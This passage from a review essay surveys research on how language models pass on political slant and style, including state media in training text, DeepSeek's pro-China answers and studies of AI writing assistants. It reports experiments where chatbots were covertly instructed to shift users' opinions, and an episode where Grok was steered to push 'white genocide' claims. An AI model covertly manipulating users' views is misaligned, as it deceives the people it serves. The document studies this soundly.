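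State media can also influence a model after its training ends, because many assistants search for documents before they answer. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from the state media of countries with competing territorial claims, and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The articles moved the models' answers towards the publishing country's claims, and articles in English did so most strongly. Supplying articles from all the claimants made a model's answers more consistent across languages, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia. The study used Wikipedia as its standard of accuracy, though that standard is itself open to argument for disputed borders.

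Training text can lean politically without any government's involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English documents used to train Olmo 3 and two other open models, and used language models to classify them. Most documents were neutral, and about 5% of the pre-training ones leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in pre-training text, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in Olmo 3's post-training text.

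The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in their own training text at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the training text caused the positions. The result also doesn't show which text a model took its positions from, because the pre-training collections correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Comparing training stages is more informative. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, so post-training is unlikely to have created the lean.

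### Propaganda or ordinary opinion?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do. A model that answers more favourably in Chinese would then reflect ordinary opinion, much as a model trained on British and French newspapers might describe Napoleon differently in each language. The Llama experiment provides some support for this explanation, because even general Chinese web text made the answers more favourable.

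National loyalty does not fully explain the differences between languages. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on the same topics, although both were in Chinese and came from controlled papers. If loyalty were the full explanation, answers about free countries would also be warmer in the national language, and they are not. Differences of opinion are also a poor explanation for why models repeat more falsehoods in one language than in another. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China users had spread. It concluded that Mandarin users are far more likely to encounter such falsehoods.

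The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a government that controls the press influences both what people believe and what they dare to publish. Censors delete criticism, and people who fear punishment never write it. The Chinese web therefore records the opinions that people could safely express. A model could reproduce those opinions faithfully and still overstate public support for the government.

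Researchers could learn more by comparing models' answers in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, with their answers in traditional Chinese, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use. If ordinary opinion among Chinese speakers in general explained the results, the answers should be similar in both scripts. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a starting point, with 1,200 questions in both scripts and in English. However, the spillover between scripts seen in the Llama experiment would blur the difference. Comparing models' answers with surveys in which people can criticise their leaders anonymously would be a more direct test.

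### Owners, regulators and instructions

To separate the effect of language from that of ownership, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave the same writing tasks to two American and two Chinese models. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, and asked for letters, reports, stories and other texts about each. A language model then labelled the stance of every text. For the issues about China, the results were:

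| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o mini prompted in Chinese was almost twice as likely to respond favourably as DeepSeek V3 prompted in English. On these topics, the language of the request mattered more than the company's nationality. On issues about the United States, the company's nationality generally mattered more, and the Chinese models were more critical. Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger effect than nationality.

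Translation may account for some of the language effect. One of the largest differences was on "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, but the Chinese version could also describe a country's ordinary efforts to gain influence abroad.

#### DeepSeek

Other DeepSeek models show a much stronger effect of ownership. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, R1 was more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in both English and Chinese. In the newer *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time. The English answers already described China's system as "whole-process people's democracy", so the small gap doesn't show that the model is neutral.

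An audit that compares only languages would miss this, so *Cross-Model Audit* also compares models with one another in the same language. It gives each combination of model and language a strength s, chosen so that the probability of i being judged more favourable than j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

V4 Pro had about 40 times the strength of the average model on questions about China, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average model.

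The law gives DeepSeek a reason to produce such answers. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The answers alone do not show how the company complies, since it could select different pre-training text, reward different answers in post-training or filter the output. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them. That change looks deliberate, because web text does not change so abruptly on one subject.

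False claims are common in Chinese models too. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five of them repeated or failed to correct pro-China falsehoods in 60% of NewsGuard's tests. Refusals are a less reliable sign of state control, because V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in *Model Audit* while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

In a test of ten commercial models, American companies' models also sometimes behaved as if other countries' political restrictions applied to users outside those countries (Fortune, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran the test and calls this "censorship-by-proxy". The prompts concerned five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

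#### Grok

An owner can also change a chatbot's wording without retraining it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. As Waight and colleagues recount, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's standing instructions. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

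The episode in May was easy to notice because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. An instruction to describe strikes as disruptive, or to leave out one party's arguments, would be much harder to notice. Publishing the instructions helps, but it doesn't show what examples and ratings a company used in post-training.

#### Comparing the two kinds of influence

An owner's direct control over a model can have a very strong effect. GPT-4o was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English 84% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o 99% of the time. Post-training may not explain all of the difference between the two models, because the companies also used different pre-training text. An owner can act within hours and in every language at once, but only on its own products. Its standing instructions apply only within its own service, but the effects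 of post-training an open-weight model reach everyone who downloads it.

Influence through the press takes years and is strongest in one language, but it reaches every developer who trains on the web. It is also harder to trace. Someone who reads a government newspaper can take its owner into account, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer can't tell that its wording began as an official script. Most users ask in one language and never see the answer they would get in another. A company could remove this difference by translating every question into English before answering, but its Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English text has.

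Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but the researchers expect them to try. Governments also have more direct means. China uses them, and the US government has made demands about ideology in the models it buys. Developers could try to remove propaganda from training text, but they would first have to decide what counts as propaganda, and most of the Chinese examples come from sites that look like any other.

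## Experiments on people who write with AI

Researchers test whether a model's wording changes what people write and think by randomly assigning some people to write with an assistant and others to write without one, or with an assistant that behaves differently. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the assistant caused it.

### Whose style people end up with

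For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept one by pressing tab.

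Indian writers accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions they saw in each task, and Americans accepted 19%. Writers accepted only 12% of all suggestions shown, because those who typed past the suggestions saw many more of them. Even so, accepted suggestions made up about 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to favour American culture. In a trial, telling it to do so made little difference, because the model already suggested Western things until the writer mentioned something Indian. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most of the writers ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 who did not.

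The suggestions had more effect on how people described their own festivals and food. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without the suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had them, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity of all the texts on each topic, since hand-picked examples prove little. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. This rise doesn't show which group's writing changed, and texts partly written by the same model would resemble each other anyway, so the researchers also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations,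 and American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

The emails are better evidence of a change in style, since the writers had no reason to mention festivals or dishes in them. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country in 83% of the emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar is unlikely to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

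Participants may have been more willing to accept suggestions because they earned $2 however long they took, and suggestions cut the average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Someone writing to a real boss has more reason to be careful. However, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between the countries. In its experiment with 149 people, suggestions supplied 44% of the average Indian text and 18% of the average American one.

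#### Japanese and American emails

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether Western writers would resist a style that was foreign to them, which an experiment with Indians and Americans cannot show. In their preregistered study, 86 Japanese and 89 American workers each wrote three emails to an imagined boss in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could open and edit an AI-written draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. In the direct request for leave, missing a friend's wedding was "truly not an option for me". The indirect version apologised for "this selfish request".

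The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and "would it be possible to". Without help, Japanese workers used more of them than Americans did. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed when people started from a draft:

| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

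Each group's writing changed most when the draft's style was foreign to it. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the average email came from the draft. If people keep nearly all of any draft, their emails will end up close to its style, and those whose own style was furthest from it will have changed most. This explanation is simpler than Sakai and colleagues' interpretation that mismatched drafts have a stronger influence. The result mainly shows that people did not edit the drafts back into their own style.

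The experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most, and translated them so that both groups saw the same ones. The models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese worker's assistant already adapts to some extent. The analysis also excluded anyone who had not opened both drafts: 3 of 89 Japanese workers and 50 of 139 Americans, some of whom said they wanted to sound genuine or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

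Americans took on a foreign style as readily as Japanese workers did, so the influence depends on whose style the assistant uses by default, not on one culture being weaker or more deferential. Developers set that default through their choice of text, raters and instructions. The three models that wrote the drafts, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all come from American companies, and Sakai and colleagues describe them as the most widely used in both Japan and the United States. American office workers are therefore much less likely than Japanese ones to depend on an assistant with foreign defaults.

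These experiments compare countries rather than dialects, so they do not show whether assistants also draw speakers of AAE towards SAE.

### Opinions

Suggestions can also change what people think about the subject they are writing on. In 2023 the computer scientist Maurice Jakesch and others found that writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes the main experiments on this effect as an extension of a project Jakesch began.

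The newer paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could see whether the arguments alone would have the same effect.

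Afterwards, the people who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who had written without help. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions, so copying the model's words does not fully explain the shift. That last comparison is less certain than the others, because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

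In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance to measure how far each person moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who had an assistant again moved towards the model's, while the control group's did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

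The researchers do not know why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the model's arguments easiest to remember. If either of the first two explanations is right, the effect might be weaker for people who often write about the subject and already have a settled view.

#### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

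Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. Whether a biased assistant could do that depends on how often people use it to write or talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, after which some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic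 income.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.

The chatbot usually had no opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more opportunities. Rarity does not explain everything, because people whose usual conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded by them. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

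It would be easy to conclude that hidden persuasion is weak and open persuasion strong. The writing experiments count against that:

| What people did | Was the persuasion open? | Shift on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrote an essay on the topic with biased suggestions | No | Almost 0.5 |
| Used a biased chatbot for eight weeks | No | 0.05 |
| Discussed the topic once with a persuasive chatbot | Yes | 0.49 |

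The topics and questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Although the biased suggestions were as hidden as the remarks about basic income, they moved people about as far as the open conversation did. In both cases where the effect was large, people spent the whole session on the topic. Biased wording is therefore likely to matter most when someone uses an assistant to write about a disputed subject, for example in a student essay or a campaign leaflet.

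About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. This suggests how often a chatbot has an opening to argue about an issue such as basic income. But every reply it writes is formal or casual, direct or indirect, and in one language variety or another, so the small effect of covert arguments is no reason to expect a small effect on style.

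A company might also achieve more than this experiment did, because it could train the model to persuade instead of only instructing it, or accept a higher risk of discovery. That risk was present even in the experiment, where people with the biased version were slightly more likely to think that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it.

### Judgements about other people

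Bias can also pass from an assistant into what people write about someone else. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies were the same for men and women except for names and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a version of Llama 3.3 instructed to consider only experience and skills, and some with a version instructed to follow gender stereotypes.

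When students worked alone, the share of sentences about goals, independence or achievement was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 24 points with the stereotyping assistant and 3 with the neutral one. It was wider with the stereotyping assistant because plans for women had fewer such sentences, while plans for men hardly changed. Plans written by the stereotyping model alone had a gap of 34 points, so the students removed some of its bias but passed on most of it.

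The instruction to stereotype was far stronger than anything an ordinary user is likely to meet, and each combination of assistant and gender had only about 20 students. The neutral version is more informative about normal use. It suggests that a model can make people's writing less stereotyped than it would be without help, although the gap in the students' unaided writing was only just statistically significant. Other experiments that Hossain and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, an assistant without measurable bias had no effect on students' feedback to each other. In another, people wrote stereotypical stories even when the assistant suggested words that went against the stereotype.

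#### Choosing candidates

Employers who use AI to screen applicants often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and others in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models that preferred one race. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates without AI, so the bias came from the simulated models.

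The 90% figure is the highest the researchers found, not an average. It doesn't measure how biased real models are, and the audits of recent models mostly found small gaps or none. But it does show that a human reviewer may be a poor safeguard. Reviewers who follow a model 90% of the time, and otherwise choose evenly, pass on 90% of its bias, however large or small that bias is.

People may defer less if they form a view of their own first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in about a third of cases. Judging faces is very different from hiring, but evidence from a real recruitment platform fits the same idea. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who searched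 the database themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than automatic matching did, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. Naaman similarly turns to AI when writing only after putting down some thoughts without it.

### Warnings, and what remains afterwards

Telling participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others straight afterwards.

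Warnings worked better in three experiments on diagnosis, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). People diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. They first classified 60 samples with advice from an AI that systematically made one kind of mistake, then 25 without it. People who read beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who were warned and used the AI still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

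The results probably differ because the tissue samples had right answers that anyone could check by looking, and warned participants knew what to look for. Someone writing about the death penalty has no such check and may find a biased argument reasonable. Suspicion does seem to help in conversation, where it is clearer that the chatbot is arguing for a position. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

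Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues tried a different kind of warning. Before the writing task, they showed some people a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about topics like family, work and religion. The share of text that came from suggestions fell from 36% to 24%, and the texts became less alike. The fall was smaller and not statistically significant in two other versions of the experiment, where people first answered the same questions themselves. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked simply by reminding people that the assistant was not neutral.

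Some effects last after people stop using the AI. Participants in Vicente and Matute's study kept making the AI's kind of mistake when tested without it. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

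The effect of the covert arguments about basic income may have faded faster. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, 0.06 among those who had one within a week, and 0.03 overall. The people with recent openings were not randomly selected, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Much less is known about style. Sakai and colleagues observed people for one session and did not ask them to write another email without a draft, so the study does not show whether people learned the assistant's style or used it only when given a draft. The difference may not matter much to the people who receive the emails. Someone whose email program offers a draft every day will keep sending messages in its style, and colleagues may come to expect that style from everyone else.

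## Observations of public writing, speech and AI detection

If assistants change how people write, the change should appear in newspapers, conversations and university applications as well as in experiments. Studies of these sources cover far more people than an experiment can, but they rarely establish a cause, because people were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT and much else changed after its release in November 2022, including the subjects in the news.

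### Favourite words in 34 languages

Models use some words far more often than people do. To identify these words without a hand-picked list, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences in each language from 2020 and 2021, and cut each sentence in half. GPT-4.1 mini received the first half and continued it. Juzek then compared its continuations with the original endings and gave each word the score

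log [ (m + ½) / (h + ½) ],

where m is the number of model continuations that contain the word and h is the number of human ones. The added halves prevent division by zero. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 model continuations and 16 human ones, which gives a score of 5.75. "Additionally" occurred in 421 and none.

Models favoured words with similar meanings in many languages. Verbs such as "emphasise" and "highlight" ranked among the top 200 words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns such as "importance" did in 20. Juzek suggests that models may learn these preferences mainly from English text and English-speaking raters, then carry them into other languages.

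The top 20 words that the model overused in each language became 15.1% more common on average in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while words that the model and people used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages, by 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, and fell in eight, by 33.2% in Persian. With the top 50 words, the average rise was 9.9%.

Part of this variation may come from the news collection, whose mix of websites changes from year to year. Juzek could not correct for this because the sentences are not labelled by source. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, some of the words were already rising slowly before ChatGPT and rose faster afterwards, so models may have sped up an existing trend.

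### From writing to speech

When a journalist pastes in an AI-written sentence containing "emphasise", the word's count rises even though the journalist hasn't adopted it. Unscripted speech avoids this problem because speakers can't paste. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in all. Twenty AI-associated words became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. The change varied widely by word, with "surpass" more than doubling in frequency and "crucial" and "realm" becoming rarer.

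Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, went further towards showing a cause. The data in their revised paper run to April 2026 and cover 824,634 podcast episodes that software identified as unscripted conversation. For each word ChatGPT favours, they built a *synthetic control*, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that its frequency matched the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release. The mix's frequency after the release is an estimate of how often people would have used the favoured word without ChatGPT.

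Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, and slightly below it in sports podcasts. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. The words ChatGPT favours most showed no such rise after those dates, so a slow change in fashion is an unlikely explanation.

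The rise in "delve" had reversed by early 2026, when the word was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. OpenAI's newer models use it less, and by then many people regarded it as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms throughout, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

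The experiment shows that a chatbot can change someone's choice of words for a few minutes, and the podcasts show a change that lasted more than a year. Neither shows that using a chatbot changes an individual's speech for that long. Some of the podcast speakers may never have used ChatGPT and may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or articles. Such indirect influence would matter more to the spread of a model's language than direct use, since it would also affect people who avoid assistants.

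### What changes when a model edits

Counting words does not reveal changes to an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by language models. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented on each draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

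The students typically changed their use of any part of speech, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives. Even when asked for only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Much of what they removed was first-person experience, which may be the best evidence a writer has when their group is missing from official statistics.

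Some edits reversed the meaning. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. It also removed the student's "perhaps".

The researchers then looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference that forbids reviewers from using AI to write their reviews. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to AI. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. This is a difference of 0.3, not "a full point" as stated in the paper's abstract. AI-written reviews commented on reproducibility more than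 twice as often and on clarity less often. Both reviews concerned the same paper, so its quality can't explain these differences. They could still come from the reviewers, since someone who hands a review to a chatbot may already be a more lenient or less careful judge.

Abdulhai and colleagues' trial of 100 writers has a similar weakness. People who let the model write much of their essay took a neutral position more often than people without a model, but they had chosen to rely on it that heavily, so the model may not have caused the difference.

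### Is language becoming more uniform?

The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the broadest claim about these changes, that models make people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning more alike. Like the argument by Gillings and colleagues, its argument starts from models' tendency to use common wording. It holds that writing converges on the norms of English-speaking, wealthier groups rather than on a neutral average. As evidence from outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues cite a loss of stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific papers.

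Other researchers have looked for this loss and not found it. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became more varied and the papers became harder to read, a shift that began before authors could have used ChatGPT. Papers with varied vocabulary can still converge if they all draw on the same large set of words, so shared phrases are a more direct test. These became more common from 2021, again before ChatGPT, but were back at their historical level by 2026.

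People can also use the same words for different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) tests this on computer code, where wording and approach are easier to separate than in prose. Its data are 61,565 programs that people submitted to machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Such programs often need an arbitrary starting number, and many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026.

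Variable names and routine commands also became more alike, but approaches to the problems did not become measurably more similar over time. Burtch suggests that people leave details to the assistant and make the main decisions themselves. But approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code. Competing on Kaggle also gives people a reason to try something different. Someone who asks an assistant for a condolence letter has no such reason and may leave both the words and the ideas to it.

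#### A measure that responds to length

Much of this debate relies on the cosine similarity of texts, which researchers calculate with software called an encoder. They treat a rising average as a sign that people are saying more similar things. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that the average can rise just because the texts get longer.

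A simplified example shows how. Suppose the first number in each list stands for what all English comments have in common, the second for taxes and the third for gardening. A short comment on taxes might be (3, 1, 0) and a short one on gardening (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is

(3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 9/10 = 0.90.

If both people write more on the same subjects, what their comments share may grow faster than what differs, giving (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). The similarity is then 25/26, or about 0.96, even though one comment is still about taxes and the other about gardening.

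The pattern was much the same in real comments. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to different lengths. With the DeBERTa encoder, the average similarity was 0.904 for the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 for the first 150, even though the people and subjects were the same.

Later tests by Liu and Shu undermined a study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, compared with their earlier trend. Those comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments get lower similarity scores, so the score had been falling, and when it levelled off, this appeared as a rise above the trend. To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the original difference between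 conservatives and liberals. When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Some findings of homogenisation hold despite the flaw. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment in which some people received AI-generated ideas for short stories, and the assisted stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones with all three encoders they tried. Studies that follow a website over time are more vulnerable. Liu and Shu surveyed 12 of these, including one by Burtch, and none of those they could check had corrected the similarity measure for length. There is therefore good evidence that people increasingly share certain words, but much weaker evidence that public writing contains fewer ideas.

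### The dispute over "delve"

Once readers associate a word with AI, they may suspect anyone who uses it. Ugwuanyi traced "delve into" in the NOW corpus, a collection of online news from many countries. The phrase occurred between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024.

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in *The Guardian* for AI systems' frequent use of "delve". AI companies had hired workers in Africa to write and rate example answers, and the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Hern wrote that the result was a system that "writes slightly like an African". Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, made a similar argument on LinkedIn and asked readers whether they had toned down ChatGPT's "flowery" language.

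The corpus provides little support for this explanation. "Delve into" was most frequent in news from places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This evidence is not decisive, because Hern's claim was about business English and the corpus contains news. A better test would examine the answers that the raters wrote and preferred, allowing for instructions that may have discouraged them from writing as they normally would. Ugwuanyi also objects to Hern's phrase "the final indignity", which described African English coming to sound like AI. Ugwuanyi reads the phrase as implying that African English is legitimate only when it doesn't resemble a machine's.

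The word "delve" is poor evidence that a particular person used ChatGPT. Even if AI caused the word's entire rise in 2023, about a third of that year's uses would have occurred anyway, and the share would be higher among people who had always used the word.

One Nigerian who replied to Paul Graham's tweet wrote that teachers had flogged many Nigerians for using local languages at school, and that people in the West now doubted their knowledge. Another said that foreign students already faced professors who assumed they were cheating. Readers thus treated the formal English that schools had demanded as a sign of fraud, much as Flores and Rosa's theory predicts.

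### Detectors and second-language writers

AI detectors can mistake human writing for AI output. In 2023 researchers tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector got wrong had especially low perplexity, meaning their wording was easy to predict. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of them as AI-generated.

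According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its own software made significantly more mistakes with second-language writers only on texts under 300 words. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, for whom the evidence so far is anecdotal.

Newer results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Almost none of these texts could have involved modern AI, yet the share that a detector flagged ranged from 0% to 100%:

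| Detector | Human-written manuscripts flagged |
|---|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% |

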